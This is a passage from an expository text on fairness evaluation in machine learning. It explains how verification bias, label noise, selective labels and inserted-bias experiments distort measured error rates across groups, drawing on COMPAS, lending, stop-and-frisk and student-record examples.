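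The correction assumes that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among patients with the same classifier result, the decision to check someone doesn't depend on whether that person is really positive. Doctors violate this assumption if they tend to check unflagged patients who have symptoms that the classifier can't use. Suppose the 86 they check include 20 of the 50 missed positives instead of 5. The corrected estimates are then 200 missed positives and an FNR of 80%. If the hospital has recorded the symptoms, an evaluator can account for them, for example with multiple imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes many times using what is known about each patient. Arifin and Yusof compare several corrections for this kind of data, including two new ones, in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), but all of them still need the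 missing-at-random assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on very few patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 400 people with normal scans, of whom 40 have a biopsy. If the biopsies find five cancers, the corrected FNR of the scan is 43%. It is 23% if they find two, 13% if they find one and zero if they find none. They also examined a real study of a cervical cancer test in 435 women, with a reported corrected FNR of zero, and calculated that one missed case would have raised it to 30%. A fairness audit estimates the FNR separately for each group, so each estimate depends on even fewer patients.

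*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) compares corrections for verification bias using a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because software had detected a lesion on his scan. Begg and Greenes's method would infer the condition of the other 220 from him alone. Day and colleagues recommend that studies check a random share of the people who screen negative. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports a study that did so for rheumatic heart disease, giving a full heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of the rest.

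If doctors check nobody in the unflagged group, the measured FNR is 0%, the measured FPR is 100% and the correction can't be calculated. A lender faces this extreme form of selective labels when it wants to know how many good borrowers it refused.

### When the test labels are wrong

Suppose the right people are in the test set, but a random 40% of B's positives have a negative label. As with the flipped labels in the previous section, the measured FNR is still 15.9% but the measured FPR is 35.4%, because the evaluator counts correct alarms as false ones. In general,

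measured FPR = (1 − ρ) × true FPR + ρ × (1 − true FNR)

where ρ is the share of people labelled negative who are really positive. Of every 100 members of B, 50 are negative and another 20 are positives with the wrong label, so ρ is 20/70. Even a perfect classifier would fail the test, with a measured FPR of 28.6% for B and zero for A.

The effect is smaller when positives are rare, because the mislabelled people then make up a smaller share of the people labelled negative. If a tenth of B were positive, mislabelling 40% of them would raise the measured FPR only to 18.8%. Mislabelling negatives as positive distorts the FNR instead. In the original example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, if 40% of B's negatives were labelled positive, the measured FNR would be 35.4% and the measured FPR would still be correct.

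When the errors aren't random, both rates can be wrong. Suppose doctors overlook the mildest cases in group B, so that the 40% of positives with the lowest scores have a negative label. The people still labelled positive all score well above 0, so the measured FNR is 0%. If doctors instead overlooked the 40% with the highest scores, the measured FNR would be 26.4%.

Labels that come from another model may share the classifier's mistakes. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied a model that marks the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. They scored its output on 76 scans twice, once against experts' markings and once against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert-marked scans. The average overlap score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the second model. None of their 63 tests for differences between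 groups was statistically significant with the experts' markings, but 11 were with the second model's, all for age.

The age gap was smaller when measured against the model's markings, at 0.6 points out of 100 instead of 2.7. It became statistically significant because scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much, which made a small difference easier to detect. Juni and colleagues consider the gap clinically negligible under either set of labels. They contrast their result with earlier work on breast MRI, in which machine-made labels made the gap itself look larger.

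### How much label bias would change the conclusion?

Evaluators often suspect that some labels are wrong without knowing which ones. A sensitivity analysis calculates how many wrong labels it would take to overturn a result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies one to COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher FPR and a lower FNR for black defendants than for white ones. The positive outcome is reoffending, but ProPublica's data recorded only new arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. They find little evidence of such a mismatch between offending and arrests for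 violent crime.

Their main analysis assumes that police never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended, and that the records of black defendants are correct. The unknown quantity, α, is the share of white defendants who reoffended without being caught. (It can also stand for the extra share compared with black defendants.) Moving these hidden reoffenders from the negatives to the positives gives

true FPR = (recorded false positives − flagged hidden reoffenders) ÷ (recorded negatives − all hidden reoffenders)

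true FNR = (recorded false negatives + unflagged hidden reoffenders) ÷ (recorded positives + all hidden reoffenders)

Nobody knows how many of the hidden reoffenders the score flagged, so Fogliato and colleagues calculate the error rates as if it flagged all of them and as if it flagged none. The same method works for group B in the bell-curve example, where 200 of 1,000 members are positives with a negative label. B's true FPR and FNR are both 15.9%, but an evaluator who knew there were 200 such members, and not who they were, could conclude only that each rate is between 9.5% and 49.5%.

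For white defendants, the recorded FPR of COMPAS was 23% and the recorded FNR was 48%. What matters is the share of white hidden reoffenders whom the score flagged as high risk:

- If it flagged more than 52% of them, the true FNR for white defendants is below 48%, and the FNR gap between the races is smaller than it looks.
- If it flagged fewer than 23%, the true FPR is above 23%, and the FPR gap is smaller than it looks.
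- If it flagged between 23% and 52%, both gaps are larger than they look.

The share can't be both above 52% and below 23%, so hidden reoffending by white defendants can't shrink both gaps. Fogliato and colleagues think it unlikely that COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders more often than the ones police caught. If it didn't, the true FNR gap is at least as large as the gap in the records.

A common defence of COMPAS is that its error rates differ only because black defendants reoffend more often. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, both races would have the same true rate of reoffending. For most ways of dividing those defendants between high and low scores, the gaps in error rates would be wider than the recorded ones.

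Another defence is that COMPAS is calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score are equally likely to be rearrested. A small number of hidden reoffenders could change this finding. If 7% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS would fail one standard test of calibration whatever their scores, and 4% could be enough, depending on their scores. On a second test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough if they all scored 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could share a score, the number rose only to 30.

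Missing arrests can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders relative to black ones. The difference could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

These are worst cases, and the paper's supplement says hidden reoffenders are probably spread across the scores, which would make the true range narrower. The 20 people could overturn the calibration result only if they all had the same score. The analysis shows that the arrest data can't show whether COMPAS is calibrated without some assumption about who avoids arrest, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is miscalibrated.

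Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extend the method to selection bias and to combinations of biases. They judged that each of 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research had at least one of three problems: poor stand-ins for the real outcome, selection bias, or outcomes that the decision-maker had influenced, as when a bank's interest rate affects whether a borrower can repay. Realistic amounts of bias often made the possible range of a fairness measure too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the most robust to these biases and equal precision the least. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, similarly conclude that comparing a model's performance across groups may not be valid without explicit assumptions about how people were selected into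 the data.

### The same bias in training and in testing

The table shows how each bias affects group B when it is present only in the training data or only in the test data. Without bias, B's FPR and FNR are both 15.9%. The training column assumes that the model can distinguish the groups. The result for severe cases in that column is new. If B's training positives are centred on 2, the model's cut for B is 0.5.

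| Bias in group B's data | In training: B's true error rates | In testing: B's measured error rates for the fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records, but typical ones | Close to 15.9% on average, but unpredictable | Correct on average, but with a wide margin |
| Three quarters of positives missing at random | FPR 4.5%, FNR 37.9% | Both correct, but precision falls from 84% to 57% |
| Only severe positives included | FPR 6.7%, FNR 30.9% | FPR correct, FNR 2.3% |
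| Nine in ten people with scores below 0 missing | Both 15.9% if the model is flexible enough | FPR 65.4%, FNR 1.9% |
| Outcomes known mainly for flagged people | Both 15.9% if the model is flexible enough and has every feature that affected both checking and the outcome | FPR too high, FNR too low |
| A random 40% of positives labelled negative | FPR 3.6%, FNR 42.3% | FPR 35.4%, FNR correct |

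## Theory of training and test data that share one bias

When a biased dataset is split at random into training and test data, the same bias affects the model and the test. Whether the test reveals the harm depends largely on whether the model can predict the bias from people's recorded features.

### A pass mark that differs by group

Suppose two groups, A and B, of 1,000 students each take an exam. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Everyone who scores 50 or more deserves to pass, but the school has recorded a pass for students in group B only if they scored 60 or more. Of the 500 students in group B who deserve to pass, 159 have a recorded pass and the other 341, who scored between 50 and 60, do not.

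A model that knows each student's score and group can reproduce the records exactly by setting the pass mark at 50 for A and 60 for B. On test data from the same school, it makes no measured errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails 341 of the 500 members of B who deserve to pass, so its actual FNR for B is 68%.

On the same test, a fair model with a cut of 50 for everyone passes 341 of the 841 members of B who have a recorded fail, so its measured FPR is 41% for B and zero for A. An evaluator who trusted the records would reject this model and approve the unfair one.

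An evaluator who compared pass rates would at least have a reason to investigate, because the unfair model passes 50% of A and 16% of B. But they would see the same figures if only 16% of B deserved to pass.

Fawkes and colleagues describe a company that trains a model to predict employees' performance reviews from their CVs, then checks the model's fairness on held-out reviews. If managers mark some groups down, the held-out reviews are marked down too, so the check could fail to reveal the bias. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe a hospital that uses past healthcare costs as a stand-in for patients' need for treatment. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members have to be sicker to run up the same costs. The hospital could enforce equalized odds on the cost data and still require minority patients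 to be sicker before it selects them.

### When the errors are random

In the bell-curve example, suppose a random 40% of B's positives have negative labels in both the training and the test data. The model's cut for B rises to 0.80, as before, which gives a true FNR of 42.3% and a true FPR of 3.6%. This time much of the harm shows up in the test, because random mislabelling of positives doesn't distort the measured FNR. It is also 42.3% for B, against 15.9% for A.

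The measured FPR of 19% is wrong. It makes B seem to get slightly more false alarms than A, when B actually gets far fewer.

The two examples differ in who has the wrong label. In the school, every wrong label belongs to a member of B who scored between 50 and 60, so the model can learn exactly where the errors are. Nothing identifies the random 40%, so the model can't reproduce those errors person by person. The errors only move the model's cut, and the remaining positive labels show how many positives the new cut misses.

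The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other faults from the previous two sections, assuming that the model can tell the groups apart and is flexible enough to fit the data. Group A has no errors in the pass-mark example, and an FPR and FNR of 15.9% in the others.

| Fault in B's training and test data | True FPR, FNR for B | Measured FPR, FNR for B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes recorded only from 60 | 0%, 68% | 0%, 0% |
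| A random 40% of positives labelled negative | 3.6%, 42.3% | 19%, 42.3% |
| Three quarters of positives missing at random | 4.5%, 37.9% | 4.5%, 37.9% |
| Only severe positives included | 6.7%, 30.9% | 6.7%, 6.7% |
| Nine in ten people with scores below 0 missing | 15.9%, 15.9% | 65.4%, 1.9% |

When positives are missing at random, the test correctly measures the damage to the model. When only severe cases remain, the model misses B's positives about twice as often as A's, but in the test it appears to miss them less than half as often. In the last row, the model is fair but the test shows a large gap between the groups.

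### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

Random mislabelling doesn't change the true-positive rate, so developers can sometimes use that rate to undo the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a learner trained on biased data can find the best classifier for the true population if it has to satisfy equal opportunity on that data. This holds even if the size of the bias is unknown.

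In the model, each group has a best rule, and the two rules mark the same share of their groups positive. Each rule is wrong about a randomly distributed fraction η of people in its group, with η the same for both groups and below one half. Only the data for group B, which is a fraction r of the population, are biased. Positive examples from group B stay in the data with probability β_pos and negative examples with probability β_neg. Each remaining positive example then gets a negative label with probability ν.

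Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the best rule marks half of each group positive, and η is 20%. In each group, the rule then marks 500 people positive, of whom 400 truly are, and misses another 100 positives. The data include everyone, but 40% of B's positives are labeled negative. Of the 500 members of B whom the best rule marks positive, only 240 are labeled positive and 260 are labeled negative. A learner that minimizes errors on these data will therefore prefer marking everyone in B negative to using the best rule.

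| Rule | Errors in A's records | Errors in B's records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for both groups | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| Best rule for A, everyone in B negative | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Everyone negative | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Equal opportunity rules out the second option, because its true-positive rate is 80% in A and zero in B. To mark everyone in B negative, the learner would also have to mark everyone in A negative, which would add 300 errors. The best rule has a recorded true-positive rate of 80% in both groups (400/500 in A and 240/300 in B), so it satisfies the constraint and the learner chooses it.

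Blum and Stangl show that this works, with unlimited data, whenever two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β_pos − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − η(1 − 2ν)β_pos] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased data than marking everyone negative, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than marking everyone positive. The proof shows that only these two extremes need checking, because any other rule that meets the constraint can be replaced, without adding errors, by one on a straight line between the best rule and an extreme. The number of errors changes linearly along that line, so it is lowest at one of the ends.

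In the example, recovery works as long as fewer than 75% of B's positives have the wrong label. A large, clean group A makes recovery easier. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both inequalities hold however many of B's records are missing or positives mislabelled, as long as some positives and negatives remain and not all the positives are mislabelled.

Other remedies work in fewer cases in this model. Equalized odds recovers the best rule when B's positives are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. In the example, the best rule violates equalized odds because its recorded FPR is 37% (260/700) for B and 20% for A. Demographic parity can fail even when positives are only missing. If half of each group is positive, the best rule is perfect and half of B's positives are missing, then the rule marks half of A's records positive but only a third of B's remaining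 records.

Developers could also give B's positives extra weight until positives make up the same share of B as of A. That works in Blum and Stangl's model if B's positives are either missing or mislabelled, but it can fail when different kinds of bias are mixed. Suppose a quarter of each group is positive and the best rule predicts every true label correctly. B has 200 positives and 600 negatives, but only 200 of the negatives reach the data, and 100 of the positives are labelled negative. The data then has 100 positive labels and 300 negative ones for B, the same proportion as in A, so the developer doesn't change the weights. On B's data, the best rule and a rule that marks everyone negative each make 100 errors, so the learner could choose either.

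An evaluator whose test data share the training data's bias might not recognize the recovered classifier as the right one. In the main example, it satisfies equal opportunity on such data but not equalized odds. It also makes 320 recorded errors in B, while a classifier that marks nobody in B positive makes 300, so an evaluator who compared accuracy in B would prefer the second classifier, even though it is useless.

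### What breaks the recovery

The theorem differs from the earlier bell-curve result because Blum and Stangl's population has no borderline cases. With η at 20%, everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being positive, so a learner can set its threshold anywhere between those values and still make the most accurate decision for everyone. In the bell-curve example, people's chances vary smoothly, so any shift in the threshold changes some decisions. Requiring equal true-positive rates there moved both groups' thresholds to 0.26 and left an FNR of 22.8%.

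Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, turn this into a general proof. They show that the constrained learner applies shifted thresholds to people's true chances of being positive, and that recovery works if these thresholds stay inside the empty range. The error rate can then vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit and the groups have the same share of positives. For populations with borderline cases, they let the classifier decline to judge the people in the middle. In the bell-curve example, the constrained classifier and the best classifier disagree only about people whose true chance of being positive is between 50% and 62.5%, about 6% of each group.

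The groups must also have equal shares of positives. Akpinar and colleagues tested this condition with simulated data in which 40% of B's positives were missing from the training set. They used equalized odds as the constraint, which Blum and Stangl's theorem also covers when positives are missing. When the best rule marked half of B and 80% of A positive, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of B. In that population, the best rule has a true-positive rate of about 60% in B and 86% in A, so any constraint that equalizes these rates excludes that rule.

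Akpinar and colleagues also found that recovery needs a lot of data. Their model had only seven parameters, and group B was a fifth of the population. The constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84% of people after training on 300 records, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000, averaged over all levels of missing positives. With 3,000 records, unconstrained training did better when a fifth or fewer of B's positives were missing.

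They found no recovery from mislabelled positives either, but that doesn't contradict the theorem, because they imposed equalized odds rather than equal opportunity. In a separate demonstration, they scored models on both biased and clean data. As they added bias, a fairness correction seemed to help more on the biased data, but it hardly improved performance on the clean data.

The bias may also recur, as when the same prejudiced reviewers check each new round of labels. Sharma and Deshpande show that it can then grow until the conditions for recovery no longer hold. In the example above, if reviewers wrongly changed a tenth of B's remaining positive labels to negative in every round, recovery would fail in the fourteenth.

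Most importantly, the bias has to be random among people in the same group with the same true outcome. In the pass-mark example, the model that copies the records already has a recorded true-positive rate of 100% in both groups, so an equal-opportunity constraint changes nothing. Favier and colleagues likewise show that minimizing a measure of unfairness on biased data doesn't always produce the fairest result. A developer therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the errors are random before relying on the theorem.

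### When past decisions choose the records

Selective labels are a common source of nonrandom bias shared by training and test data, as when a lender trains and tests a classifier only on the people it approved. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) examine what happens when a developer equalizes error rates on such data and then uses the classifier on all applicants.

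Positive again means repaying the loan. Suppose good borrowers in both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. In the past, the lender approved members of A with scores above −1 but members of B only with scores above 0. It therefore refused 2.3% of A's good borrowers and 15.9% of B's, and none of those it refused are in the data.

A developer now sets a threshold for each group so that the classifier refuses 20% of the known good borrowers in both. The classifier satisfies equal opportunity on this data. But the good borrowers missing from the data have even lower scores than those in it, so the classifier refuses all of them too. Its true FNR is 21.8% for A and 32.7% for B.

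Kallus and Zhou call the remaining difference residual unfairness. When the FNRs in the data are equal, it is

TPR_A − TPR_B = (FNR_A in the data − true FNR_A) − (FNR_B in the data − true FNR_B)

where the true-positive rates on the left are for the target population. In the example this is −1.8 − (−12.7), or 10.9 points. What matters is the difference between the groups in how far selection moved the FNR at the chosen thresholds. If it moved by the same amount in both, the classifier would be less accurate than it seemed, but equally so for A and B.

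They trace the gap to what they call "disparate benefit of the doubt". In lending, this means the lender was willing to accept weaker scores from good borrowers in one group than in the other. In the strongest form, the good borrowers from group A in the data score lower overall than A's good borrowers as a whole, while those from group B score higher overall than B's good borrowers as a whole. Then no equal-opportunity classifier fitted to the data can disadvantage A relative to B, and at least one disadvantages B.

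A sensible lender would probably favour high scores in both groups, so Kallus and Zhou also prove a weaker version in which selection can lower the measured FNR in both groups, but must lower B's by more than A's at every pair of thresholds within some range. Any equal-opportunity classifier with both thresholds in that range then disadvantages B. Similar results hold for false positives.

They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Any classifier that had the same true-positive rate for both groups among approved borrowers, at any level between 58% and 95%, disadvantaged that group among all applicants. Each applicant's chance of past approval equalled their chance of repaying, so the gap arose even though the simulated lender treated equally creditworthy people alike.

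The direction of the gap depends on how people were selected. Kallus and Zhou treated accepted credit-card applicants as the whole target population and removed some of them from the training data. When they removed the tenth with the lowest incomes, the resulting classifiers disadvantaged younger people over a range of thresholds. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the classifiers disadvantaged older people.

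If selection depends on group alone, there is no residual gap. For example, a lender that approved a random half of applicants from group A and a random tenth from group B would have few records for B, but the good borrowers in those records would be typical of good borrowers in B.

If an evaluator tests a classifier only on people it accepted, as when doctors check only the patients it flagged, the measured FNR is zero for every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap in equal opportunity is then always zero.

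### Reweighting the people who are present

If the lender kept the applications it refused, an evaluator can correct the error rates by giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants. For a person with features x in group a, Kallus and Zhou use the weight

w(x, a) = P(in the target population | x, a) ÷ P(in the labelled data | x, a)

and estimate the true-positive rate as

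TPR for group a = total weight of a's positives whom the classifier marks positive ÷ total weight of all a's positives

with both totals taken over the labelled data.

Suppose a group includes 100 good borrowers with high incomes and 100 with low incomes, and the lender approved 80 of the high earners and 20 of the low earners. A new classifier would accept 72 of those 80 and 8 of those 20, so its measured true-positive rate is 80%. To correct for the lender's selection, each approved borrower gets a weight of 1 divided by the approval rate for their income level, which is 1.25 for high earners and 5 for low earners. The corrected true-positive rate is (72 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) ÷ (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 130/200, or 65%. The corrected false-negative rate is therefore 35%, compared with a measured rate of 20%.

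The correction assumes that data are missing at random, which here means that people with the same recorded features and group are equally likely to be positive whether or not they are in the data. Kallus and Zhou consider this reasonable if the old decision used only recorded features. The assumption can fail if creditworthy applicants turn down the loan because they have a better offer elsewhere. The method also needs some people of every kind in the data. In the earlier example, the lender approved nobody in B with a score below 0, so reweighting the approved borrowers cannot correct for the absence of these people.

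An evaluator could instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show that errors in those predictions affect the measured gap in proportion to the share of each group that the lender refused. Suppose the lender refuses half of B and a fifth of A, and the model underestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by 10 points in both groups. The estimated share of creditworthy people is then too low by 5 points in B and 2 points in A, which creates a gap of 3 points even if the groups are identical.

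### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou applied the reweighting to data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police officers stopped people in public, questioned them and sometimes searched them. Officers recorded around 600,000 stops in 2011, and about 90% led to no evidence of a crime. The police have no such records for people they didn't stop.

Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon. It predicts innocence, meaning that a search would find no weapon, so "positive" means innocent. A false negative is an innocent person whom the classifier flags for a stop and search, and a false positive is someone with a weapon whom it does not flag.

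They then set thresholds to equalize error rates on the stop records and estimated what would happen if police used the classifier across the whole city. In the records, the classifier wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group with equal opportunity, and 14% with equalized odds. The table gives the estimates for the city.

| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | People with weapons missed, equalized odds |
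|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Under equal opportunity, an innocent white Hispanic person was almost twice as likely to be targeted as an innocent white person. Equalized odds narrowed that gap, but the classifier also missed more armed white people than armed people from any other group.

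These are estimates, because nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops to match each police precinct's racial make-up in census survey data, with a maximum weight of 10. They assumed that race and precinct capture the main biases in who was stopped. For this to hold, residents of a given race and precinct would have to resemble the stopped people of that race and precinct in every other recorded feature, including sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. Residents and stopped people with the same features would also have to be equally likely to carry a weapon.

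The assumption about reasons for suspicion is hard to believe, because officers stopped people partly for things like "furtive movement", which most residents presumably don't display at any given moment. The estimates are weaker evidence of the exact error rates across the city than of the broader point that equal error rates among stopped people may not hold in a population with a different mix of races and precincts.

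They also depend on the choice of target population. If officers used the classifier only to decide whether to go ahead with stops they were already considering, the stop records would be much closer to the right population. Fawkes and colleagues raise the same issue for hiring. A firm that women know to avoid might treat its few female applicants fairly, so a test on its applicants would miss the discrimination that keeps other women away.

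### When officers know more than the records show

The missing-at-random assumption also fails if police act on something they don't record. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that prejudice in selecting people can then make a model more favourable to the group that suffered from it.

Suppose 100 pedestrians look identical in the data, but officers can see that 20 are behaving suspiciously. Ten of those 20 carry contraband, as do 4 of the other 80, so the true rate is 14%. Officers who search only the 20 find contraband in half of their searches, and a model trained on those searches predicts a 50% risk for everyone who looks the same in the data. If officers are so prejudiced against a group that they search all 100, the model predicts 14%. The model therefore predicts a lower risk for members of a group when police search that group more indiscriminately.

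Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". It also occurs in hiring, where a prejudiced manager may hire only exceptional members of a group, and a model trained on their performance then overestimates the group's other applicants. Bias reversal requires that the records contain outcomes only for people the decision-maker selected, that the decision-maker applies a different standard to one group, and that unrecorded information affects the decision. The recorded outcomes must also be accurate, which they would not be if officers planted evidence.

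They tested the idea on stop-and-frisk searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as unrecorded and removed some searches to simulate different levels of prejudice. As the simulated police became more biased against black pedestrians, fewer black pedestrians appeared in the top half of predicted risk.

Rambachan and Roth's result doesn't refute Kallus and Zhou's, because a model could become more lenient towards a group and still have unequal error rates. Rambachan and Roth study how many members of a group a model would select for a search, while Kallus and Zhou study whether it makes errors at equal rates across groups. Kallus and Zhou also assume that no unrecorded information affects both selection and the outcome.

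The reversal also depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. If the label is the officer's decision to search, or if the developer counts everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing, then more prejudice against a group raises its predicted risk. The second choice turns missing outcomes into label bias, though it can look like harmless data cleaning. A test set prepared the same way would contain the same made-up negative labels.

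## Experiments that insert a known bias into the data

Researchers can't measure the true gap between groups in ordinary records, so some create data in which they can. They take a dataset, treat its labels and its mix of people as correct, and add a known bias to a copy, for example by changing some boys' passes to fails. They train a classifier on the biased copy, then test it on data with the bias and on the same data without it. The first test gives the result that an evaluator would get from a random split of the biased data, and the second is treated as the true result.

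### Why fairness seemed to cost accuracy

Many studies have found that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Most of them measured accuracy on data with the same biases as the training data.

The school with two pass marks shows how this can mislead. Switching from the model that copies the school's records to the fair model closes a 34-point gap in pass rates. Measured against those records, the switch lowers accuracy from 100% to 83%, because the fair model's predictions differ from 341 of the 2,000 recorded results. All 341 of those recorded results are wrong, so the switch raises accuracy from 83% to 100% when measured against the correct results.

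In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan added label bias to simulated data and to the COMPAS records, where they treated the recorded reoffending as correct. They also sampled the COMPAS test data so that both groups had the same share of positives. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones. "Fairer" here means closer to demographic parity, so the experiment doesn't directly concern error rates.

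The result depends on the groups being alike. When Wick and colleagues left the real difference between the groups in the COMPAS test data, the fairness requirement at first lowered accuracy, even on the original labels, and raised it only after they added a lot of label bias. This is expected, because a perfect classifier violates demographic parity when the groups differ.

Wick and colleagues concede that their argument can look circular, because if the truth is assumed to be fair, making a model fairer should bring it closer to the truth. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. NeurIPS accepted *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) for its ideas, although reviewers were unhappy with the experiments, according to the meta-review.

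### Four ways to damage student records

In March 2026, Legast and colleagues published a much more detailed experiment. They started from student records in which male and female students had nearly equal results. Male students did slightly worse, so they serve as the disadvantaged group. "Positive" means passing the course.

| Dataset | Students | Male share | Pass rate | Male pass rate minus female |
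|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course at school | 649 | 40.9% | 84.6% | −5.7 points |
| The same course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 81.2% | 0 |
| Open University science course | 7,040 | 81.7% | 48.2% | −2.5 points |
| Open University social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | 48.7% | −2.6 points |

To make the balanced version, they removed some of the girls who had passed.

Their label bias lowers the scores of male students before applying the pass mark:

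biased score = score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

where β sets the strength of the bias. Female students get the noise but no penalty. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.3, every boy loses 3 points. A boy with 12 then fails a course with a pass mark of 10, unless the noise happens to lift him back over it.

The other three biases remove students instead of changing their results. "Random selection" removes male students regardless of their scores. "Self-selection" mostly removes male students with low scores, as if weak candidates had not applied. "Malicious selection" removes male students who passed and female students who failed, chosen at random from each group.

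Legast and colleagues applied each bias at several strengths and trained three kinds of model: a neural network, a single decision tree and a random forest. They trained each model with no fairness correction and then with each of eight corrections. The results below are for random forests, which were the most accurate and stable.

### What the damaged test data got wrong

They scored every model with five measures. Accuracy, demographic parity and equalized odds appear in earlier sections. The other two are a consistency score, which measures whether similar people get the same prediction, and an inequality index, which measures how evenly correct and favourable predictions are spread across individuals.

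Label bias distorted accuracy, equalized odds and the inequality index, but had no effect on demographic parity or consistency, because neither of these uses the labels. Favier and colleagues had already derived this for demographic parity. Models always looked fairer on the inequality index when it was computed with the damaged labels than with the clean ones.

Selection bias distorted all five measures, but never as much as the worst label bias did. After self-selection, the male students left in the test set are unusually strong, so a model passes many of them and demographic parity looks better than it should. After malicious selection, too few of the remaining male students deserve to pass, so a fair model seems to discriminate against them.

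Random and malicious selection both remove people at random within each group and label, so in theory they change equalized odds only by chance. Equalized odds and consistency were the two measures that changed least under selection bias. Self-selection should affect equalized odds more because it removes the weakest students first. The male students who failed and remain in the test data therefore tend to be close to the pass mark, where a model is most likely to pass them by mistake, so their measured FPR should be too high.

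The fairness corrections were also ranked wrongly when they were tested on biased data. With label bias in the science course, two corrections gave the best results on clean labels but looked poor on biased ones. Three others looked good on the biased labels but lost a great deal of accuracy on the clean ones, so an evaluator who had only the biased labels would have chosen one of these three.

Under selection bias, a demographic parity gap close to zero on the biased test set was a sign of an unfair model. The models that did best on clean data showed roughly the same gap on the biased test set as before any correction, because the gap came from the test set. Legast and colleagues found no reliable way to infer a model's real behaviour from its biased scores.

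### What the damaged training data did to the models

On clean test data, label bias made the models less accurate and less fair. In the social science course, where fewer than 12% of students are men, overall accuracy hardly changed, but comparing men with women still showed the harm.

Random selection had little effect beyond shrinking the dataset. Malicious selection also had little effect, except at extreme strengths, as long as the features predicted the outcome well. The second result is more surprising, because malicious selection changes the ratio of positives to negatives in each group, which shifts the classifier's cutoff. When Legast and colleagues reduced the Open University data from 17 features to the 9 least informative, malicious selection made the models clearly less fair.

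The bell-curve example can explain this. With positives centred on 1 and negatives on −1, losing three quarters of B's positives raised its FNR from 15.9% to 37.9%. If the scores separate positives from negatives better, with centres at 2 and −2, the same loss raises the FNR only from 2.3% to 4.9%. The log-odds shift by the same amount, but the cut moves half as far, and far fewer people have scores near it.

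Ceccon and colleagues compared under-representation with label bias on seven datasets, keeping the test data free of inserted bias. They split one dataset by two characteristics, which gave them eight comparisons between groups. The table shows the gap in true-positive rates, in percentage points, for six of them. A positive gap means the model missed a larger share of positives in the disadvantaged group.

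| Positive outcome and groups | No added bias | 80% of group's records missing | 20% of group's positives mislabelled | All of group's positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men (Adult) | 8 | 9 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-ray, women and men (NIH) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin condition, dark and light skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Good credit risk, younger and older people (German) | 7 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
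| Employment, other ethnicities and white people (Folktables) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No reoffending, black and white defendants (COMPAS) | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

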